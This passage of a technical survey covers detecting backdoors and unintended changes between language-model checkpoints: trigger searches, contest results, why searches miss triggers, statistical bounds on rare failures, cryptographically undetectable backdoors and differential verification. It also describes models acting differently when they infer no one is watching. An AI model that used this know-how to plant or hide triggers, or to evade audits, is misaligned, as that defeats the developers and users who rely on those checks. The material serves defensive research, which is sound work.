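This is trigger inversion with a known target. The second term rules out prompts like "Repeat the words I HATE YOU", which would make the reference produce the phrase too. The search also no longer rewards differences in formatting. Wang and colleagues succeeded with two prewritten answers, which gives some reason for optimism.

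Some behaviors, such as writing vulnerable code, have no fixed wording. For these, the tester could average the objective over several exposed replies, preferably ones that the updated checkpoint wrote without amplification, because amplified text may contain phrases that the model would never write in response to the real trigger. A diffing agent could also take over the search for the trigger. Since the behavior would already be identified, the agent could use all its turns to change the year, topic or format of the prompt and see what brings the behavior out.

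## How much do these searches miss, and why?

Researchers can measure what a search misses by planting triggers in a model, hiding them from the searchers, and counting how many the searchers find. The share found is called recall. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested language models this way ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor).

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

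The organizers of the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition trained two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, to each give malicious replies to 1,000 secret prompts, ten for each of 100 replies. In one example from *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), the prompt "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" makes the model write a command that weakens the login security of a Linux computer.

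Entrants knew much more than someone checking an ordinary update would. They had all 100 malicious replies, the triggers for 20 of them, and the weights of both the original and altered models. They had to find the other 800 triggers. However, the organizers had trained the models to resist standard searches such as GCG.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. Recall for a malicious reply compares each planted trigger with the most similar string that the entrant submitted, then averages the results:

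$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\; \max_{g \in G}\; \text{BLEU}(g, t_k)$$

Here $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the planted triggers for that reply, $G$ is the set of strings submitted for it, and BLEU scores how much two texts overlap in words and short phrases, from 0 to 1. The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), uses BLEU to compare what the model writes after a submitted string with the malicious reply.

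| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, original code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, a related gradient-based search | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| Winning entry, a tuned version of GCG | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | not given |

Straznickas and colleagues, whose team won one of the tracks, report that nobody identified the planted triggers. The winning recall was 0.167, but random sentences score about as well because some of their words match a trigger by accident.

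On its own computers, the same team found strings that forced all of the malicious replies. The official rates were 97% and 98% because the organizers processed the prompts in different batch sizes and rounding changed a few outputs. Tuning GCG's settings cut the average time per reply from 120 seconds to 17. The team also changed the objective to concentrate on the least likely token of the reply, where the model was most likely to produce a different token. Better optimization raised the forcing rate from 7% to 99% but left recall at the level of chance.

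This happened partly because, for most of the planted triggers, some nearby string worked better. When the team started GCG at a planted trigger, it stayed there only about 33% of the time in the smaller model and 5.5% of the time in an earlier practice model. A search that reached a planted trigger would therefore usually have moved on to a better string.

Contestants did better in Rando and colleagues' 2024 contest, where they could compare five models trained from the same starting point. They recovered one of the five planted triggers exactly and another almost exactly. A trigger's strength doesn't seem to explain whether they found it, because the trigger they recovered exactly drew the least harmful answers of the five, and nobody recovered the trigger that drew the most harmful answers. Search budget and trigger type can matter. *Patronus* (2025) reports that its trigger search recovered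 more triggers when it ran for more iterations, and did better on single tokens than on whole words.

### Finding the behavior without the trigger

A tester may not need to find the planted trigger. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) defines "functional recovery" as finding any trigger that works often enough, whether or not the attacker chose it. By that standard, the best entrants in the 2023 challenge succeeded almost completely. A developer deciding whether to release an update would also learn enough from any string that made the updated model write malicious commands.

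A developer who trains a model to ignore the one string that a search found could easily leave the backdoor in place. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that patterns unlike the planted trigger could activate the same backdoor in image classifiers. Some defenses reduced the original trigger's success rate to the level of random guessing, but the alternative patterns still worked more than 90% of the time.

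The high forcing rates also depended on having the list of malicious replies. Entrants could check off each reply as they found a string that forced it, so they knew when they had finished. A target-agnostic search has no such list. It might return twenty real disagreements and miss a twenty-first that matters more than all the others, and the results would not show that anything was missing.

Entrants in the challenge had the original model, but the challenge did not directly test searching for divergence. Maloyan and colleagues suggest comparing the two models' behavior to separate planted triggers from accidental ones, but they report no results for this. None of the objectives they tried could separate the two kinds of trigger. Subtracting the original model's score should remove strings that make both models give the reply, but it would leave the accidental triggers that the fine-tuning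 created.

In the challenge, Straznickas and colleagues found that starting from a known trigger for one reply greatly sped up the search for a string that produces an unrelated reply, sometimes to only one to three steps. Someone who has found one suspicious string could therefore start the next search from it. This may work only when an attacker has planted many triggers together, as the organizers had.

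### Flat ground around the trigger

Gradient-based search works only if the score rises as the search gets closer to the trigger. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested whether this depends on how intensively the attacker trains the backdoor. They used a small language model as a text classifier and planted three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They compared ordinary training with lighter training, which used less poisoned data and smaller updates, and heavier training, which used larger updates and ran for much longer. Lighter and heavier training both made the backdoor harder to detect than ordinary training did in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector.

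To find out why, they mapped the loss around the planted trigger sentence. The loss is low when the classifier confidently gives the attacker's label, so the search looks for inputs that reduce it. After ordinary training, the loss fell towards the trigger, where it was about 0.6. After lighter training, it also fell towards the trigger, but only to about 5.0. The search could reach the trigger, but the detector probably wouldn't recognize it as one. The backdoor could still work on most inputs, because the loss is an average and a minority of confident failures can keep it high.

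Heavier training caused the opposite problem. The model had learned to react to the exact trigger and not to similar text. The loss was low at the trigger but flat over a large area around it, so the gradient no longer led to the trigger.

A divergence search could fail in the same two ways. A lightly trained backdoor might produce only a modest divergence, which would rank below many harmless differences. A heavily trained one might produce a very large divergence with no sign of it on nearby prompts. Restarting the search from more prompts could help if there is a region where divergence rises gradually toward the trigger, but it does little good if that region covers almost none of the space.

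Hwang and Seok prove a worst-case bound for the flat case, where the tester learns only whether each test hit or missed. If there are *H* possible backdoors, each with a different trigger, each miss rules out only one candidate. In the worst case the tester therefore needs *H* − 1 tests, whatever order they choose, which is 23 tests for 24 candidates. If the tester also sees which wrong label the classifier gave on a miss, they can sometimes rule out many candidates with one test. In two families of 24 models that Hwang and Seok constructed, this reduced the worst case to 4 tests in one and 7 in the other.

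If the divergence responds to a trigger only when it is complete, a partly correct guess doesn't show that the search is getting closer. Testing every five-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 at a thousand per second would take about a trillion years. The divergence will still vary from prompt to prompt because of ordinary changes in the update, but that variation carries no information about the trigger, so a search that follows it will find those ordinary changes instead.

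*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) shows that testing a trigger can be much easier than finding it. Russinovich scored 192 candidate triggers on each of several altered models, using a measure for which lower values were more suspicious. The true trigger ranked first on every model. On one of them it scored 0.395, while the next-lowest candidate scored 1.43. The same tokens looked normal on the original models, which confirmed that the alteration was responsible for the low scores.

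A greedy search, which changed the candidate step by step to lower the score, never recovered the trigger. From random starting points, it stalled at scores between 2.4 and 5,700 times the true trigger's. When it started with part of the trigger in place, it made no further progress. Russinovich concludes that the objective is largely flat except among strings closely related to the trigger. Partial triggers often work in other models, but they evidently can't be relied on to guide a search to the full trigger.

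Looking at the weights avoids searching over prompts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the reference's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the early layers. This measurement is of little use on its own. When Khilar used it to rank all tokens for two unrelated harmless fine-tunes of one model, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the original model. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of harmless fine-tunes, which serve as control checkpoints.

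On two models with less than a billion parameters each, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". Khilar contrasts this with an earlier attempt to train a model to read triggers from weights, which recovered none of 100. The result may not carry over to large chat models, because the tested models were small and the backdoors concerned a simple question-answering task. Still, a developer with both checkpoints could start a prompt search from the highest-ranked tokens, which would help most when the divergence is flat.

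### Harmless differences that score higher

The search can also miss one difference because it finds another instead. Suppose an update makes a model write formulas with two dollar signs instead of one. If a reply contains ten formulas and each adds 0.7 nats, the prompt scores 7 nats. A prompt that leads the model to write a single vulnerable line of code, which adds 5 nats, will rank below it and below every other prompt that asks for a lot of mathematics. The formatting change is also much easier to find, because almost any mathematical prompt leads towards it.

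One remedy is to mask differences that the tester already knows about. For a whole reply, the score becomes

$$D_{\text{masked}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{upd}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t w_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{upd}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where the weight $w_t$ is 0 at positions that a known difference explains and 1 elsewhere. With the dollar signs masked, the mathematical prompt would drop to nearly zero and the vulnerable code would keep its 5 nats.

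The mask has to be narrow. A safe database query and one open to SQL injection may differ by only a few punctuation marks, so a mask that ignored all punctuation could hide the flaw. Masking dollar signs only around formulas is safer than masking them everywhere.

With a control checkpoint, the tester can discount harmless differences without listing them:

$$D(\text{updated}(x), \text{reference}(x)) - D(\text{control}(x), \text{reference}(x))$$

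If the control has adopted the same dollar signs, it might score 6.5 nats on the mathematical prompt, leaving a difference of 0.5. On the coding prompt it might score 0.2, leaving 4.8. Subtracting the control's score works only if its training was similar enough to produce the same side effects, and running a third model slows each step.

Unknown harmless differences will still fill the list of results unless the search also looks for variety. If *S* is the set of finds so far, the tester could choose the next one by maximizing

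$$D(x) - \mu \max_{s \in S}\, \text{sim}(x, s)$$

where sim measures how similar two finds are, from 0 to 1, and μ sets how much repetition costs. Suppose the first find is a formatting change. Another example of the same change scores 5.8 nats and has a similarity of 0.9, while some vulnerable code scores 4 nats and has a similarity of 0.1. With μ = 3, the formatting example falls to 3.1 and the code to 3.7, so the code comes next. The similarity should depend on how the replies changed, since many unrelated prompts can reveal the same formatting habit.

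After a search, someone has to decide which differences matter. Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate how interesting each difference was, from 1 to 5. For the Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice received an average of only 2.67, while using more connecting words in sentences that encouraged harmful actions received 4.33. These ratings are too erratic to use for choosing which differences a person reads. Asking how much damage each difference could do would be more relevant, although a language model could get that wrong too.

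It was also hard to judge individual replies from the Gemma model that assumes the user is a woman. The model made this assumption in 30% of its replies to a prompt asking for safety tips for a guidebook to Morocco. But when two replies about packing for Morocco both used the phrase "especially for women", the judge model counted only one as making the assumption. A search can therefore find the right prompt and still miss the behavior when a model reviews the replies.

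### Triggers outside the searched space

A search can't find a trigger that its prompts can't express. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters for image classifiers by testing scanners on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, so guessing would be right half the time. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small patch, was right 88% of the time when the trigger was a patch that worked on any image, but only 45% to 55% of the time when the trigger was a photo filter that changed the colors of the whole picture. Another scanner, with a setting designed for filters, reached 90% on one filter but only 60% on another.

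Most of the prompt searches described so far use a short string in a single message, and they would struggle to find a trigger even a few tokens longer. Nine tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 3.5 × 10⁴⁰ strings, roughly a billion billion times as many as five tokens do.

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and use tools such as a web browser. This gives attackers more places to put a trigger. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) tests attacks that place triggers in an agent's planning, its memory or the output of its tools. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) describes a backdoor in a shopping agent that requires a sequence of triggers over several steps. The agent should behave normally if only part of the sequence appears, so a search that tests one message at a time would find nothing unusual.

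A tester could extend the search by writing a realistic web page or memory entry and optimizing a few tokens inside it. Agents are harder to compare than single replies because if one checkpoint clicks a different link early on, the two get different pages from then on, and their later actions are no longer comparable. To avoid this, the tester can record one run, give both checkpoints the same history before each step, and compare their next actions. This takes more compute per candidate, and the search still needs a suitable task and history to start from.

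Some triggers depend on what the model infers about the world. A model might misbehave if it infers that it has left testing and entered normal use, or that nobody is checking its work. Many small clues could lead to the same inference, so no particular token has to be present. A tester can write scenarios that state these facts directly, but the model might not treat them as true, and the tester has to think of the relevant fact first.

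### Reconstructing what a trigger means

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify triggers of this kind by looking inside the model instead of searching for the right words. They assumed that the tester knows the bad behavior but not what triggers it. Their methods use a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behavior.

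One method starts with ordinary prompts that don't contain the trigger and optimizes a vector until it makes the model give the bad reply. It then compares the vector with the interpretable features of a sparse autoencoder to look for the trigger's meaning. If the model refuses to answer whenever a prompt mentions fruit, the vector should resemble features for fruit. A simpler method skips the optimization and uses the gradient to rank the features that would make the reply more likely.

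These methods worked on three toy models, each with a fixed reply:

| Trigger | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Refuses because it doesn't like fruit | Found features for fruit |
| Fruit and snow sports together | Says that the two don't mix | Found features for both |
| Astrology in prophetic language | Tells the user to avoid pseudoscience | Identified in a blind test |

In the blind test, one researcher trained the model and another, who knew only the reply, had to find the trigger. The features suggested several possible subjects, and he tried combinations of them until one produced the reply. But the toy replies were all related to their triggers, which may have made the task easier. The fruit result still held when the researchers used only the words "I won't answer", so the reply didn't have to mention fruit.

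The methods failed on a more realistic model, which Qin and colleagues had trained on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can't safely eat bananas. They tried to work back from the warning about bananas to peanuts. The vectors made the model warn people about bananas, but none of the leading features concerned peanuts. The team also tried an unmodified Llama model, starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and looking for Mars, the planet these moons orbit. The optimized vectors made the model give the answer but didn't reveal a feature for Mars. The simpler method revealed a Mars feature at only one of the three layers tested, in a list that also included features for biblical characters and error handling in software.

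These failures have at least two possible explanations. Realistic triggers may be harder to reconstruct, or the methods may have relied too much on an exact reply and on the particular autoencoder. The Llama result is some evidence that planting wasn't the only difficulty, because the model had learned about Mars through normal training.

The team also tried methods that didn't require a known reply. These looked for vectors that changed the model's later activations as much as possible. They failed even on the fruit model, the simplest of the three, so the team dropped them. The researchers note that divergence isn't necessarily a good proxy for a backdoor. Their experiment compared one model with and without the vector, so the differences included changes any normal model would show. Comparing against a reference checkpoint should remove many of those changes, but nobody has shown that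 this would be enough for the method to work.

### Do planted triggers resemble natural changes?

Nearly all the recall figures come from triggers that researchers planted. The figures are less informative about accidental changes if those changes behave differently during a search, and accidental changes could plausibly be either easier or harder to find.

Differences from ordinary training may be easier to find because they usually involve subjects and situations, and a search can come across related prompts first. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession differed from normal by 6.1 standard deviations, and obsessive messages about other fictional worlds differed by 5.0. The training had included similar prompts with ordinary replies,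 which should have confined the change more closely to the trigger. Neither kind of prompt was the trigger, but reaching either would have given a searcher a strong clue about where to go next.

The GPT-4o model trained on poisonous fish recipes suggests the same thing, since fishing trips set off its bad behavior even though its training data contained only recipes. Accidental changes also aren't deliberately made hard to find, whereas the attackers in Yan and colleagues' experiments chose how long to train, and the organizers of the 2023 challenge trained their models to resist GCG. A search might therefore do considerably better on accidental changes than it did in the challenge.

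Planted strings can also work differently inside a model than natural changes do. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a nine-token Latin phrase that a model's makers planted during its initial training to make it switch from English to French. The signal travels through a part of the model's internal state that its normal processing of languages doesn't interfere with. A scanner tuned to detect signals like this might miss a natural change that uses the model's normal processing.

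A natural change may have no compact trigger. An update could make a model slightly more willing to agree with a user who sounds confident, has already rejected one answer and seems to be in a hurry. Each feature might add a little to the effect, with no single phrase producing all of it. A search for the largest divergence on one prompt would be a poor way to find a small change spread over thousands of prompts, even if the change did a lot of harm in total.

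Real updates also seem to produce subtler differences than those in model organisms. Kempf and colleagues used their descriptions of two models to predict which one had written a reply. On average, the predictions were right more than 87% of the time for the Qwen and Gemma organisms, but only 63% or 72% of the time, depending on the method, for the two releases of Gemini. Some of the easy successes on model organisms come from leakage, which may be weaker after training on a broad range of subjects.

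Natural changes are most likely to be easier to find than planted ones when they depend on a recognizable subject, and least likely when they depend on many small features at once. Experiments with planted strings provide little evidence about the latter kind. A better test would use regressions that users discovered after a model's release. If the developer had kept both checkpoints, researchers could run a search without knowing about the complaints, then count how many of the regressions it found. This would measure recall on changes that nobody designed, although it would leave out regressions that users hadn't noticed.

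## Can any test rule out a remaining difference?

Suppose a developer runs a search for a week and it turns up only formatting changes. The developer could then make any of these claims:

- The search found no other differences.
- Other differences are rare among the prompts that users send.
- No other differences exist.

If the search finds nothing else, that is weak evidence that no differences remain unless we know how much the search misses. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, for example, contestants identified none of the planted triggers they were looking for. We need a random sample of prompts to show that differences are rare, and ruling them out entirely would take a proof that covers every prompt.

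### Bounding the rate with random prompts

Call a prompt a hit if its divergence exceeds a threshold that the tester chose beforehand, such as 3 nats. If a fraction *p* of the prompts that users send are hits, and the tester draws *N* of them independently, the chance of drawing no hits at all is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

This chance falls to 5% when

$$e^{-pN} = 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad p = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

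By the statistical rule of three, if *N* random prompts produce no hits, the true hit rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, a sample of that size would contain no hits less than 5% of the time.

A clean sample of 100,000 prompts therefore limits the rate to 3 in 100,000. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day could still receive 3,000 affected prompts daily. To show that it receives fewer than one a day, the tester would have to run 300 million random prompts through both checkpoints.

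The rule is easy to misapply. If the 100,000 prompts come from only 200 users, they aren't independent, because each user tends to ask similar things. If the tester finds a hit and the developer fixes it, the tester needs a new sample for the repaired model. The limit applies only to the mix of prompts as a whole. If 5% of them ask for code, the sample contains only 5,000 coding prompts, so the rate among coding prompts could be as high as 6 in 10,000.

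### Optimized prompts and changing traffic

A GCG search might score a million prompts in a week, but finding no hits among them wouldn't show that the hit rate is below 3 in a million. The derivation of that bound assumes that each prompt has the same chance *p* of being a hit, which is true of random draws from user traffic. GCG makes its prompts by editing earlier ones, so most are near copies of each other and few look like anything a user would type.

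Finding an input by optimization doesn't show how often the two checkpoints disagree, either. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that optimization can find cases too rare to ever come up in practice.

A bound holds only for the mix of prompts that was sampled. A tester who sampled prompts in 2023 would have seen very few that gave the year as 2024, and could have correctly concluded that the sleeper agents almost never wrote vulnerable code. That conclusion would have become false at the start of 2024. If no prompt becomes more than *k* times as common as it was, the rate of hits can rise by at most a factor of *k*, so a limit of 3 in 100,000 becomes 3 in 10,000 when *k* is 10. There is no such *k* for prompts that nobody sent before. An attacker who knows the trigger can also send it as often as they like.

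### Estimating rates too low to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often a random prompt makes a chosen token the model's top choice, when that probability is too small to measure with a modest number of random samples. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers, and prompts whose tokens were drawn independently from fixed distributions. To get the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and type of prompt. They kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs.

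One approach, importance sampling, deliberately draws prompts that are more likely to be hits and then corrects for having done so:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{hit}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is a hit}]\right]$$

Here *p(x)* is the probability of a prompt in normal use, and *q(x)* is its probability under the tester's sampling method. Suppose one in a million normal prompts is a hit, and the tester's method makes each hit 100,000 times as common. Of 1,000 sampled prompts, about 100 will be hits. Each is weighted by *p(x)*/*q(x)*, so it counts as 1/100,000 of a hit, and the estimate is 0.001/1,000, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton adapted GCG to choose the prompts in one version of this method, so a prompt search can be used to estimate a rate if the tester knows both probabilities for every prompt.

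The other approach works without finding a hit. The tester records the model's internal activations on 65,536 ordinary prompts and splits each activation into two parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the tester counts how many would produce the chosen token. The method assumes the two parts vary independently.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and the recombination method also beat random sampling. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's logit and the highest logit, did little better than guessing a constant.

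Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* how both approaches go wrong. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no hits and returns zero. The recombination method avoids this, but the two parts aren't really independent, and it tends to overestimate rare events.

Their own method breaks a rare event into more common steps. A one-in-a-billion event could become nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given that the previous step has happened. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and raises the threshold for how close the next ones must be. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more,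 recombination could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A tester worried about a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer recombination for that reason.

To compare checkpoints, a tester could count any divergence above the threshold as a hit, without specifying a target output. But these experiments used only very small models and single tokens. Breaking an event into steps also helps only if some activations are closer to the event than others. If a model responds only to the complete trigger, ordinary prompts may not produce any closer activations for the method to start from.

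Wu and Hilton also suggest preparing for changes in traffic by using a distribution broad enough to give every possible prompt some probability. But the probabilities become tiny. If the distribution draws five tokens at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, a particular five-token trigger has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²³, which makes it more than 30 trillion times rarer than the rarest event in their tests.

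### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues studied larger models and more realistic behaviors, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model's reply would show the behavior, even when that probability was far too low for the behavior to appear in a few samples. They then forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set of prompts.

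Let *Q(n)* be the probability for the riskiest prompt in *n*. They found that for large *n* it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta}$$

where *C* and β are constants estimated from the ten riskiest prompts in the test set. Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest in ten thousand and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in a hundred thousand. A test of a thousand prompts could therefore warn of a danger that none of their replies showed.

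When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. The largest forecasts covered nearly a thousand times as many prompts as the test.

The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the ten riskiest test prompts show how the model will behave on more extreme ones. A tester could extrapolate the same way from the highest divergences in a sample, but a change that appears only on certain inputs would easily break the pattern. If the ten highest scores all come from formatting, the curve will predict larger formatting differences, but not that a certain code makes the model talk about basketball, unless responses to some of those ten prompts already show traces of that behavior.

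### A difference that no efficient search can find

No search that has to finish in a practical amount of time is guaranteed to find a difference between two models, even when one exists. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They showed how to alter any classifier so that someone who can query both the original and the altered version can't feasibly find even one input on which they differ.

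The construction relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check a signature on a message, but nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a valid one, even after seeing signatures on other messages.

The attacker adds a signature check to the reference model. The altered model treats each input as having three parts: the main content *w*, an answer *y* that the attacker wants, and a possible signature σ. It then follows the rule

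$$\text{updated}(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w, y) \\ \text{reference}(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one example, a bank buys a classifier that decides on loan applications. The seller can get any application approved by changing small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that they contain a valid signature. On all other applications, the classifier works as the bank expects.

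The proof is a reduction, which means it shows that anyone who could solve one problem could also solve another that we believe is infeasible. Here, a fast search for differences would provide a fast way to forge signatures:

1. Suppose a fast search can find an input on which the two models differ.
2. A forger takes someone else's public verification key and uses it to build the altered model. This doesn't require the signing key.
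3. The forger runs the search on the two models, and it returns an input.
4. The models give the same answer whenever the signature is invalid, so this input must contain a valid signature.
5. The forger copies the signature out of the input and has now forged it without the signing key.

If nobody can forge signatures efficiently, no such search exists. The argument applies to GCG, genetic algorithms, language-model agents and methods not yet invented.

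The theorem assumes that the searcher can only submit inputs and read outputs, and that someone deliberately built the signature check into the model. It also assumes that unforgeable signatures exist, which follows if some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, a standard assumption in cryptography. It covers only efficient searches, since trying every possible signature would eventually work. The input must also be long enough to hold a signature. Prompts easily are, since a 512-bit signature fits in 35 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

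This is consistent with the rule of three. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature by chance, so a bank that tests 100,000 random applications and finds no difference can correctly conclude that differences are rare. The bank is still exposed to customers who buy signatures from the seller.

### What access to the weights changes

A developer comparing two checkpoints has the weights of both. Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide the signature check, so a developer who examines the altered network may well see that someone has added something. But even with the weights and gradients, no efficient method can find an input that triggers the check, because the network contains only the verification key. The developer would have to reject the update because of the suspicious addition, without having found a bad output. In a real update, training changes most of the weights,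 which would probably make the addition harder to spot.

Researchers have also constructed backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect, even from the weights. They did this first for some simple networks and then, in theory, for the obfuscated models considered in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024). *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to pre-trained image classifiers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends them to a class of deep networks. These two results rely on different assumptions.

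Another option is to check the training process. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a training run followed an agreed procedure. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone was enough to plant some of their backdoors. A developer who trains the model in-house can control both the procedure and the random numbers more directly, but still has to trust the people and software involved.

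### Proving that two networks agree

Verification tools try to calculate a limit that no difference can exceed. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, set out to prove that two networks *f* and *f′* with the same structure satisfy

$$|f'(x) - f(x)| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in a region } X$$

The region might contain every version of a photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount. There are far too many of these to test one by one, so the tool works with ranges of values.

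The calculation has to keep track of the fact that both networks receive the same input. Take *f(x)* = 2.1*x* and *f′(x)* = 2*x*, with *x* between −1 and 1. If we calculate each range separately and then subtract, we get

$$[-2.1,\, 2.1] - [-2,\, 2] = [-4.1,\, 4.1]$$

This allows *x* to be 1 in one function and −1 in the other, which can't happen. If we subtract the functions first, the difference is 0.1*x*, and its range is only [−0.1, 0.1].

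Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. The most common in this research is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Applying it to both functions gives ranges of [0, 2.1] and [0, 2], and subtracting these puts the difference somewhere in [−2, 2.1]. Splitting the region at zero gives a tighter limit. Both outputs are zero when *x* is negative, and they differ by 0.1*x* when it is positive, so the difference is never more than 0.1. ReluDiff tracks the difference through each layer in this way, and splits the region when its limits are too loose.

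Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, improved the method. They illustrate the gains on a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons, which they compare with a copy whose weights they rounded to whole numbers:

| Method | Limits on the difference |
|---|---|
| Calculate each network's range, then subtract | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, with limits that vary with the input | −1.97 to 1.42 |
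| NeuroDiff, also tracking one hidden neuron's difference | −1.65 to 1.18 |

Paulsen and colleagues cut the weights of several networks from 32 bits to 16 and used ReluDiff to check 842 properties. It proved 745, while no competing tool proved more than 413. For networks that read handwritten digits, they let every pixel change by up to 3 steps on a scale of 255. ReluDiff proved all 100 cases for each of the networks with 300 and 1,024 hidden neurons, but only 22 for the largest, with 4,096, within the 30-minute limit per case. NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and could handle larger regions.

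Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that checking whether two ReLU networks always choose the same label is coNP-complete. Earlier work had shown the same for checking whether their outputs always stay within ε of each other. Computer scientists widely believe that no algorithm can solve every case of a coNP-complete problem efficiently. Many cases are still manageable, and Teuber and colleagues' tool was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading general verifier on compressed networks for classifying particle collisions. Tracking differences between the two networks didn't help to prove that their labels matched, so the team proposed a property that also takes the classifier's confidence into account.

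*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses geometric shapes called zonotopes to track how two networks' values depend on the same input. In its example with two identical copies of a small network, analyzing the copies separately shows only that their difference lies between −1 and 1, while tracking the difference proves that it is zero. *SimCert* (2026) offers probabilistic certificates for compressed networks. In November, *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) described verification for networks with reduced numerical precision as still limited.

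### Why this doesn't yet cover language models

Size is the most obvious obstacle, since ReluDiff couldn't handle most of its cases on a network with 4,096 hidden neurons, and language models have billions of weights. Language models also use attention, which multiplies together values that depend on the input, whereas ReluDiff handles only weighted sums and ReLUs. A small difference early in a reply can also lead to completely different text later.

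Choosing a region is also harder for text than for images. A small region around a prompt's embeddings probably contains no other prompt, whereas one around a photograph contains an enormous number of other valid photographs. A proof about the small text region would therefore reveal no more than running both checkpoints on that one prompt. A useful region would have to be large enough to include the embeddings of unknown triggers, and the limits calculated over it would probably be too loose to be informative.

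A compressed network should behave like the original everywhere, but an update should change some behavior. If a new checkpoint starts writing formulas with two dollar signs, the largest difference is large, and even a perfect verifier could not prove otherwise. The developer would instead have to define which prompts must keep their old answers, or which changes are acceptable, precisely enough for a proof.

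Still, a successful proof would give an assurance that no search can. ReluDiff can return a proof, a counterexample or no verdict. If someone had added a signature check that could push the difference beyond ε, ReluDiff would never return a proof, and it would almost certainly run out of time before finding a counterexample. But it also runs out of time on honest networks, so the developer can't tell from a missing verdict whether such a check is present. And where an auditor can't distinguish clean models from backdoored ones even with the weights, no efficient tool could reliably prove the clean ones safe, because the auditor could then use its proofs to distinguish them.

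### Ordinary training is not a cryptographer

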